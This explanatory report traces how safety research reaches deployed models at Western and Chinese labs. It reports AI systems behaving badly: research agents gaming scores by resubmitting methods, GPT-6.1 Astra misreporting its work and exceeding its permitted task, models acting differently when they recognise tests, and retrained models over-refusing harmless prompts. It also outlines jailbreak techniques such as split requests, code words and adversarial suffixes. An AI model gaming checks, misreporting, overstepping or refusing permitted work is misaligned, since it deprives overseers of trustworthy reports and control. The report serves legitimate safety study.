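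The paper supplied only the core of what Anthropic deployed. Anthropic at first aimed the classifiers only at biological weapons, and added slower monitors that check conversations afterwards. It offers standing rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks and works with firms that look for them on public forums and black markets. When a new jailbreak is found, Anthropic uses a language model to write many variations of it and trains the classifiers on them, aiming to finish within days or weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate work. The software around the classifiers also needed testing, because an error during the prototype trial let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer.

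Attackers still got through by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces or by having the model answer in code words. A single classifier that read the request and the answer together more than halved the number of successful attacks, but it increased the computing required by 50 percent. Anthropic reduced this with a probe, a simple detector that reads numbers the model has already computed internally. The probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1 percent. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused one in 2,000 harmless requests. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. All these figures come from Anthropic.

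Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published the design in January 2026, by which time it had already run on live traffic.

### Deliberative alignment and the Gemini probes

Events followed the same order in OpenAI's best-documented case. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to recall OpenAI's safety rules and apply them during that reasoning.

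OpenAI first shows a model a request together with the relevant rules. The model reasons about how the rules apply and then answers. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the attempts, and OpenAI keeps the good ones, so nobody has to write example answers by hand. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompt and trains the model on the request, reasoning and answer, so the model has to learn to recall the rules without being shown them. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the rules. In that round OpenAI hides the reasoning from the grader, because rewarding it directly could teach the model to write reasoning that only looks good.

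OpenAI released the full version of o1 to customers on 5 December 2024 and published the paper explaining its safety training two weeks later, on 20 December. An academic could have thought of the same training method, but would not have had a reasoning model without safety training to test it on.

OpenAI later worked with Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, to apply the same method to covert rule-breaking. In their tests, reported in September 2025, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. They warned that part of the drop might have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

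Google DeepMind has also developed probes like Anthropic's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect people using Gemini for cyberattacks. Probes that worked on short prompts failed on long ones. A typical probe averages a signal over the whole text, so a few dangerous lines in a huge file of ordinary code barely change the average. The researchers designed probes that give more weight to the strongest signals. They also found that sending a probe's uncertain cases to a language model gave accurate results with little compute. Google had deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini by the time the paper appeared in January 2026.

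A university group could have invented the new probe, but it would have had more trouble discovering that one was needed, because the fault appears in the long, messy inputs that customers send.

### Interpretability in pre-release audits

Interpretability took much longer to become useful. In October 2023 Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder on a very small language model. This tool breaks a model's internal numbers into patterns people can often name. In May 2024 they made it work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Anthropic first included interpretability tests in a new model's safety assessment in September 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

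That audit examined whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it recognised tests, which ordinary testing can't settle. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so this was a real possibility. The researchers looked for internal patterns that had grown stronger during training and found some connected with recognising artificial situations. When they suppressed such patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. This gave Anthropic evidence of how far it could trust its other tests. The company released the model anyway and published the finding in the system card.

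In an earlier experiment, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only chat with the model as a customer can, failed. The result fits the expectation that auditors find more when they have more access, but it is suggestive at most because only one team was limited to chatting.

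### Direct preference optimisation

Some widely used methods came from universities. RLHF normally requires training a preference model and then running reinforcement learning against it, which is expensive and easy to get wrong. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), from Stanford, showed that a developer can skip both steps and train the model directly on people's choices.

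RLHF looks for a model that earns high rewards without straying too far from where it started. The best such model has a known mathematical form: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by an amount that grows exponentially with the reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned this round and wrote the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. One awkward term is left over, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is then

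$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The first fraction measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the starting model. $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the comparisons.

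At the start both fractions equal 1, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the expression becomes 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693), or about 0.139. This raises $\sigma$ to about 0.535 and lowers the loss to about 0.626.

The formula works the same way whatever people prefer, so it will make a model more honest or more cheerful depending on the comparisons used to train it.

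Meta announced in April 2024, eleven months after the paper, that it had used direct preference optimisation in training Llama 3. Meta had to supply the comparisons between answers, which a university could hardly have collected on that scale. Its engineers later described two changes to the method. They excluded formatting tokens from the loss, because these appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so the loss was pushing their probability up and down at once. They also added a term to stop the probability of preferred answers from falling, which the original loss allows as long as the probability of rejected answers falls faster. In December 2024, OpenAI began offering the method to customers who fine-tune its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say little about whether they use it on their flagship models.

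### Attacks from universities

University researchers have also shown companies attacks to defend against. In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described a program that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The program needs access to a model's weights, the numbers inside it, so the researchers ran it on models whose weights are public. Some of the strings also worked on the closed chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

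The companies soon blocked the published strings, but a fresh search could produce others. A classifier that reads Claude's answers later provided a sturdier defence. Sharma and colleagues list this attack among those it helps to stop, because it checks what the model produces, however strange the request. Anthropic had to supply the training data, tune the classifier to avoid false alarms and provide the computing power to run it on live conversations. Carnegie Mellon also gained some influence over OpenAI when Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the paper on the attack, joined the company's board in 2024. He became chair of its safety committee, which can delay a release.

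The probes also build on university research. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal described linear probes as a way to study what neural networks compute.

| Result | Made at | Paper | First documented use in a leading model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 at the earliest | At least 3 months |
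| Constitutional Classifiers | Anthropic | January 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Under 4 months |
| Second-generation classifiers | Anthropic | January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, before the paper | None |
| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI | December 2024 | o1, two weeks before the paper | None |
| Long-input probes | Google DeepMind | January 2026 | Gemini, by the time of the paper | None |
| Sparse autoencoders | Anthropic | October 2023 | Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 23 months |
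| Direct preference optimisation | Stanford | May 2023 | Llama 3, April 2024 | 11 months |
| Automated attack strings | Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety | July 2023 | Broad defence in Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 22 months |

The table makes companies look somewhat faster than they are. A university publishes when it has a result, but a company can wait until the method is in use, which makes the delay look like zero however long the work took. The table also includes only successes, since nobody can date the adoption of an idea that a company quietly dropped. The 23-month delay for sparse autoencoders suggests that the type of research matters as well as the employer. A company can use a filter as soon as it catches enough attacks, but a tool for understanding models isn't useful until people can learn something they need to know from it.

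### Automated researchers and small open models

AI agents can now do some of this research, and the models they experiment on need not be large. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for fixes for ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models it tried to fix were mainly open-weight ones with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI.

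Four agents first survey the published research on a fault. Five others then spend up to 48 hours trying to fix it. Each proposes a training method, writes a short paper on it and submits the code to a monitoring model. If the monitor approves the code, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one specialised chip, receives a score and posts the result for the other agents to build on. The agents may not train the target on test questions or on answers copied from Claude or any larger model. Chen and colleagues also discard any method that clearly damages the target's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

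The score for one test is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covers:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{starting score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{starting score}}$$

Each fault has three to five tests, and a method's overall score is the geometric mean of its results on them. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another, the ordinary average is 50 percent but the geometric mean is 30 percent. A method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero overall, which stops an agent from concentrating on the easy ones.

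The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. Their best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human one on each.

The humans had a harder job, though, because they could not see a score and revise. Claude's figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. One comparison that Anthropic published makes the difference look especially large, because it sets Claude's best result on deception, 85 percent, against the average of six researchers' proposals, 20 percent. Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

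Much of this is good news for researchers without a frontier model. Anthropic has published the software, and anyone can download the target models. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus chip rental. The agents mostly refined methods from the public literature. For power-seeking, for example, 95 percent of their proposals used preference optimisation, mostly the Stanford kind. But the agents themselves run on Claude, a closed model that Anthropic doesn't sell in China, and Chen and colleagues report no results with other models in that role.

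Only a lab's own researchers can still confirm that a fix works on a frontier model. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Anthropic calls this about 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. The paper's main text gives a smaller figure, a saving of 100 to 1,000 times over published open-weight recipes. The test covered only ten faults, and the normal procedure has to deal with many more. Outsiders could not have run the test because Anthropic doesn't share partly trained versions of Claude.

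The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The monitor caught these, and none became a reported result. But it could catch only what it recognised, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail through undetected mistakes even if no agent sabotaged it. Much alignment research has no reliable test, so an automated researcher could produce convincing work with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then trust a model they had failed to align. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such problems. They first titled their report *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later removed "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized".

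If remedies for measurable faults become this cheap, good measurements will be more valuable. Agents that worked towards a single test found methods that did not carry over to other tests, so they need several different tests for each fault. Writing these tests takes judgement and patience but doesn't require a frontier model, and universities already do a lot of it. The work on deception that Chen and colleagues cite includes DeceptionBench, a test by researchers at Beihang University and Tsinghua.

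### When managers decide

In July 2023, OpenAI founded a team called Superalignment to build an automated alignment researcher. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI told Bloomberg it was spreading the team's members across its research to help meet its safety goals. But Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the fifth of computing power it had been promised.

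Leike moved to Anthropic, where he co-wrote both papers on Constitutional Classifiers. He also worked with Wen, Qiu and colleagues on *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which AI agents worked on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, a problem Superalignment had studied. Research on the team's ideas continued, but OpenAI's own models did not benefit from the work the team would have done next.

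Anthropic had tried to limit its managers' freedom in advance with the promise that helped bring the classifiers into Claude. It weakened that promise in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead. The company argues that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will set the pace. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead of the old pledge.

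This argument has some merit, since a promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody, and a risk report at least gives outsiders something to criticise. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is when managers have the strongest reasons to overrule their safety researchers. Anthropic kept its classifiers but gave up its commitment to stop if the next safeguard isn't ready in time.

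OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026 and build into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

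Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds a likely reason. OpenAI had made progress against "laziness", a model's habit of giving up when a task gets hard, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. A more persistent agent may also continue when it should stop and ask.

This is strong evidence that an in-house finding can halt a launch, the hardest of the five steps, but weaker evidence that one usually will. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after its agents' attack on Hugging Face that summer, and it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. The faults also gave it a commercial reason as well as a safety one to halt the launch, since few companies want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work.

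Anthropic's first classifiers are a better test of whether a company will pay for safety, because they made Claude more expensive to run without benefiting ordinary customers. Anthropic deployed them while it was still bound by its stricter promise.

Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not name the evaluations, so nobody outside OpenAI could use them to check whether the company holds its next model to the same standard.

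## How university and state-laboratory research reaches Chinese models

Chinese safety research spreads readily to other researchers and into modified copies of company models. There is much less evidence that it reaches the models companies release themselves. In the best-documented case, seven researchers from Peking University helped a start-up called Baichuan build its 2023 models, but it isn't clear that Baichuan used the group's best-known safety method.

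### Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, people choose the better of two answers. That choice is hard when the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, because a thorough answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

Their raters check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it falls into none of them. They then rank the answers to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Raters agreed 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

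The researchers train two models on these judgements. A reward model $R$ scores helpfulness, and a cost model $C$ scores harm. The cost model has a fixed zero point: harmful answers should score above zero and harmless ones below it. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(C(y_w,x)-C(y_l,x)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w,x)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l,x)\big)\right]$$

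In this formula, $y_w$ is the more harmful of two answers to the prompt $x$, and $y_l$ is the less harmful one. The label $s$ is +1 for an answer that raters marked harmful and −1 for one they marked harmless. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above the cost of the other. The second pushes the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it. Without the second term, the cost model could rank two answers but could not classify either as harmful or harmless.

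Training then looks for the most helpful model whose average cost stays within a limit:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(y,x)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(y,x)\right]+d\le 0$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters of the chatbot, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. To solve this, Dai and colleagues turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, $\lambda$:

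$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big[-\mathbb{E}\left[R(y,x)\right]+\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}\left[C(y,x)\right]+d\big)\Big]$$

The program alternates between updating the chatbot and updating $\lambda$. While the average cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. Once the chatbot is within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training goes back to improving helpfulness. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one aim for the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight.

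They ran the whole process three times on Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot based on Meta's first LLaMA model. From the second round on, they also attacked their own model with prompts and added the ones that worked to its training data. Raters judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. The models' Elo ratings, which are scores calculated from head-to-head comparisons, imply that people would prefer the final model to Alpaca about 89 percent of the time for helpfulness and 80 percent for harmlessness.

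Alpaca was easy to improve because about half its answers on the test were harmful. Some of the test prompts also came from the researchers' own attacks and so resembled the training prompts. Every test was a single question and answer. A company would want to see the method work on a large model in long conversations before paying for it.

The mathematics also has a weakness, because the limit applies to the average cost. If nine answers have a cost of −2 each and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is −0.9. With $d$ at zero, the model passes even though one answer is very harmful.

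*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), from the University of Massachusetts, describes several successors to Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model meets its safety limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised training, much as Stanford's direct preference optimisation did for ordinary RLHF. The Massachusetts method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes. Researchers in other countries have thus taken up the first step, the finding, helped by the code and data that Dai and colleagues published.

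### Baichuan 2

In September 2023 Baichuan released models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, including chat versions, for research and commercial use. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) lists seven authors from Peking University. At least five of them also co-wrote the Safe RLHF paper, which came out a month later.

The dates don't rule out adoption. *BeaverTails* (2023), which the same Peking University group released in July, had already described training Alpaca-7B with separate reward and cost models and an adjustable penalty. Scale doesn't rule it out either, since Baichuan's smaller model was the same size as Alpaca-7B.

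But Baichuan describes a single reward model that combines helpfulness with harmlessness, while Safe RLHF is distinctive for keeping the two separate and setting a limit on one of them. University researchers certainly worked on a model that the company released, but it is uncertain whether the company used their method. Baichuan could have borrowed the harm categories or the instructions for raters, and an outsider could not tell from the finished chatbot.

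A company that announced separate models for helpfulness and safety might not have got the idea from Peking University. Meta used such a pair for Llama 2 in July 2023, and its engineers set the balance between them by hand. Safe RLHF uses a self-adjusting penalty instead, and only that feature would be fairly clear evidence that a company had drawn on the Peking University work.

### Safer copies of DeepSeek and Qwen models

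DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, reported that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts, and found some evidence that it was much less safe than V3, an earlier DeepSeek model. R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on models from Google and Meta.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rates its model's inherent safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The company says a separate risk control system raises the safety level to a superior standard, but people who download the weights don't get that system.

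Three Chinese teams tried to build more safety into the weights of open models. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) came mainly from Tsinghua and RealAI, an AI security company that grew out of the university. Shanghai AI Laboratory described its attempt in *SafeWork-R1* (2025). Zhejiang University and Huawei documented theirs in Chinese in *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("framework").

| | RealSafe-R1 | SafeWork-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Safe |
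|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Base model | Small DeepSeek-R1 models, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 72 billion parameters | Full DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters |
| Training | 15,000 examples of reasoning that ends in a refusal | Examples of long reasoning, then three stages of reinforcement learning | Supervised safety training, then reinforcement learning |
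| Safety gain, by the builders' account | Full refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 26.5 to 81 percent (largest model) | Average improvement of 46.54 percent on safety tests | Overall defence score of 83 percent, 8 to 15 percent better than the original R1 and an Alibaba model |
| Capability cost, by the builders' account | Little or none on average, but lower programming scores | None: general scores rose 13.45 percent | Under 1 percent |
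| Adoption by the base model's developer | Not documented | Not documented | DeepSeek had no apparent involvement |

RealSafe-R1 is the simplest of the three. The researchers gave harmful prompts to the full R1 and told it to look for risks as it reasoned and to refuse if it found an obvious one. They kept only the clear refusals, 10,000 to direct requests and 5,000 to jailbreaks. Then they trained the smaller models on R1's reasoning and refusals.

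Many of the prompts came from Peking University's Safe RLHF data. This is a documented case of that work being used to change a model, though by another university. The researchers also borrowed from OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which supplies detailed safety rules. When they gave R1 such rules, its reasoning sometimes placed a dangerous request under a more lenient rule, so they switched to a plain instruction to refuse.

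Retraining reduced an automated jailbreak's score against DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model from 0.73 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 means full compliance with harmful requests.

Refusals of safe prompts rose by more than the slight increase Zhang and colleagues describe. In their own results on one test of harmless prompts, the share that the 32-billion-parameter model fully answered fell from 94 to 79.2 percent. The share fell from 90.8 to 56.8 percent for the 8-billion model and from 90 to 9.6 percent for the 7-billion model. The test is designed to detect excessive caution, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals, but no company could sell a chatbot that behaved like the 7-billion model.

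The claim that reasoning survived intact also needs qualifying. The average over five general tests rose for four of the five models, but one of those tests measures truthfulness, on which all the retrained models improved. The average of the mathematics, science and programming tests alone fell slightly, by about 0.8 to 2 points, for every model except the one with 14 billion parameters. Programming scores fell for all five models, by 0.6 points for the largest and 3.6 points for the one with 7 billion parameters.

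DeepSeek therefore had reasonable grounds not to copy the recipe unchanged. Excessive refusals declined as the models got bigger, so the full R1 might have coped well, but the largest model tested was about a twentieth of its size. A second paper, *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, found that training directly on safe responses from R1 did not significantly improve safety, and traced the failure to five risky patterns. RealSafe-R1's explicit instruction and strict filtering may have avoided the problem. An engineer who had read both papers would want to repeat the comparison before relying on it.

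**SafeWork-R1** took far more work. Shanghai AI Laboratory first used examples to teach Alibaba's model to reason at length, then used reinforcement learning to reward safety, good values, knowledge and general ability together. A third stage shortened the model's reasoning, and a fourth trained it to search for outside information and judge how far to rely on it. Three other models, which the laboratory calls verifiers, guided the training by checking for safety, values and factual soundness.

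To train the safety verifier, people sorted answers into six classes. One was "unnecessary refusal", which let the laboratory penalise the overcaution that spoiled the smaller RealSafe models. The laboratory also built software to run such training on about a thousand chips at once, more than most university groups could get access to. It repeated the process on three more models, including a 70-billion-parameter one from DeepSeek.

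The safety training may have limited the model's gain in general ability. The laboratory taught the model to reason at length in the same process, which usually improves scores in mathematics and science. A better comparison would give Alibaba's model the same reasoning training without the safety rewards, to test whether it gains more ability or about the same.

The laboratory also uses "safety" broadly, to cover values and trustworthiness as well as dangerous answers. One of its published examples is a request for snowboarding tips, with a photograph of someone doing a trick in a city. The model added that the rider should wear protective gear and check that the place was safe and legal. This is good advice, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a request for help with a pathogen.

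Shanghai AI Laboratory developed one of the other three models it retrained, InternVL3-78B, so it can use a finding to train that model and test the result without persuading a company. But Alibaba decides what goes into the next Qwen model, which far more people are likely to use.

**DeepSeek-R1-Safe** is the only one of the three built on the full R1. Zhejiang University's cybersecurity school and Huawei wrote training examples in Chinese and English based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". The examples include safe reasoning as well as safe answers. Huawei trained the model on 1,000 of its own Ascend chips, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*.

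Huawei claimed success against nearly 100 percent of common harmful requests. These include politically sensitive content as well as toxic speech and incitement to crime, so a high score could come largely from content security. When testers disguised their requests with role-play or code, the success rate fell to 40 percent. The 40 percent figure is more useful for frontier safety, since a determined attacker will use disguises. Huawei also reported almost no loss of ability. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025) lists the tests behind that claim as general knowledge, mathematical reasoning and writing about counterfactual situations. The list omits programming, where RealSafe-R1's scores fell at every model size.

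This project put a university's safety work into a model that a large company helped build and publish. The model needs at least eight Huawei servers to run, so its users are likely to be organisations, and many Chinese organisations need a model that will satisfy the regulator.

All three projects protect only the people who choose the safer copy, or whose service provider does. A bank might well prefer DeepSeek-R1-Safe for its customers, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack will download DeepSeek's original release, which hasn't changed. Outsiders can do the first four steps on their own copy of an open model, but only the developer can do the fifth.

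### Joint papers, shared researchers and founders

When university researchers write a paper with a company, they have a colleague there who already understands the result. *AI Safety in China #23* lists two such papers from September 2025. Safe-SAIL, by Renmin University, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, uses sparse autoencoders to map safety-related patterns inside language models. SafeSearch, by Tsinghua, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese developer 01.AI, automatically attacks AI agents that search the web.

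These papers are evidence of contact with the companies, but neither has a documented effect on an Alibaba or 01.AI product. Safe-SAIL may be too recent to have had much effect, since even Anthropic took almost two years to use its own sparse autoencoder research in an audit.

Other research is not yet ready for companies to adopt. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a paper by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, a social media company, about supervising AI systems more capable than people. A person who can't judge a system's answer may be able to judge a criticism of the answer, or a criticism of that criticism. In the experiments, people often judged criticisms more easily and accurately than the answers themselves. But current models struggled to criticise their own work in the same way, so a company couldn't yet use a model to do this supervision.

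Some researchers have both university and company affiliations. RealSafe-R1 has six authors, three of whom list RealAI as well as a university. This would be consistent with student internships, though they may have had some other arrangement. An intern can take a method into a company and bring practical problems back to the university. However, RealAI is a security firm, and the model they changed was DeepSeek's. Baichuan is a stronger example of university research reaching a developer because the researchers there worked on the company's own model, though it is unclear what happened to the method.

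Universities have closer ties to companies started by their own researchers. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, grew out of a Tsinghua research group in 2019, and Tsinghua professor Tang Jie helped found it. The university clearly influenced the product, because Zhipu's GLM models began as joint work with Tsinghua, but that work was on making models capable. A professor who starts a company brings the group's expertise, which may not include safety. Showing that the tie affected safety would require a specific Tsinghua safety result and a GLM model that used it.

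Zhou Bowen, who runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs the working group on AI safety standards at TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, according to ChinaTalk. He can therefore influence what companies must do even if their engineers never read his laboratory's papers. Company employees also write about policy with academics. Alibaba's Fu Hongyu and DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing wrote an article in *Science* with leading legal scholars, urging Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems.

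### Rare uptake or unpublished uptake

Chinese companies may seldom use outside safety research, or they may use it and not say so.

Some indirect evidence suggests that companies seldom use this research. Safe RLHF's code and data had been public for 15 months when DeepSeek released R1, yet DeepSeek itself described the model's built-in safety as only moderate. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a government think tank tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI and found that they rejected fewer than 40 percent of advanced attacks. Companies also have a motive not to use the research. If the regulator mostly asks about content, a filter around the model may satisfy it and be less expensive than retraining, which also risks making the model refuse more requests.

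None of this shows what the companies tried, though. DeepSeek could have trained R1 on Peking University's data and still ended up with only moderate safety, since later training can easily undo a small amount of safety training.

Uptake could also go unrecorded, because an engineer can download a public dataset and need never mention it. Western companies are hardly more open. Outsiders know that Llama 3 used direct preference optimisation only because Meta said so. A missing record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that Chinese university research goes unused.

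But secrecy doesn't explain everything, because Chinese developers can be very open about training. Baichuan published its learning rates, vocabulary size, scaling experiments and a series of partly trained models. A company that shared all that and named seven Peking University researchers as authors had no obvious reason to hide the researchers' method. Developers may be less open about safety training, since the details can help attackers, and a developer may not want to explain how it trained a model to handle political questions.

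Companies probably rarely adopt a complete method from a university, but fairly often use its data, tests and ideas without leaving a record. The evidence for the first claim is modest, and the second is mostly a guess based on how easy such borrowing is.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments. CAICT, the think tank behind the coding tests, asked them to report on their safety teams and evaluation datasets by March 2025. If CAICT published even an anonymous summary, outsiders could see how many of those datasets came from universities. Training reports would be more useful if they named the safety methods a company had tried and rejected, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the company rejected a method or never read about it.

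Researchers could also test open models directly. A model usually predicts text from its training data better than similar text from elsewhere, so they could compare a company's models from before and after the release of a university dataset. But even if a later model was trained on the dataset, the company may have collected it by accident while gathering text from the web.

A planted marker would help show whether developers use universities' safety data. A university could publish a dataset in which a few harmless requests receive an oddly worded refusal, and put the same requests on an ordinary web page with a different oddly worded refusal. If a later model used the dataset's wording, its developer had probably trained on the data deliberately. If no model did so over several years and several datasets, it would become much more likely that developers rarely use such data. Methods leave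 no such trace, so someone would have to ask the engineers whether they had used them.

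## Safety work inside Chinese companies

Most Chinese AI companies have handled alignment and safety through a company-wide compliance system, according to UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控*, which drew on a report by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. Some also do their own safety research, and in the second half of 2026 several reorganised their staff or changed a release because of risks well beyond prohibited content.

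### What a compliance department does

Chinese rules determine much of the department's work. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that companies may have to complete a security assessment and file details of a generative AI service before launching it to the public in mainland China (*Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*). Regulators can also inspect the training data, its labelling and the algorithms.

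The department therefore needs records from the engineers showing, for example, where the training text came from and what instructions the raters followed. It gives the finished model test questions, asks engineers to adjust the filters until enough answers pass, and prepares the filing. After launch it handles prohibited content, user protection and the labelling of AI-generated material.

If the department finds that a new model gives working advice on breaking into a hospital's network, it can ask for another filter. To remove the skill itself, it would have to persuade the model team to redo some of the training, which is over by then.

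A compliance officer can hold up a product until the steps the law requires before launch are complete, which a researcher with worrying results often can't do. But this power covers only what the regulator asks about.

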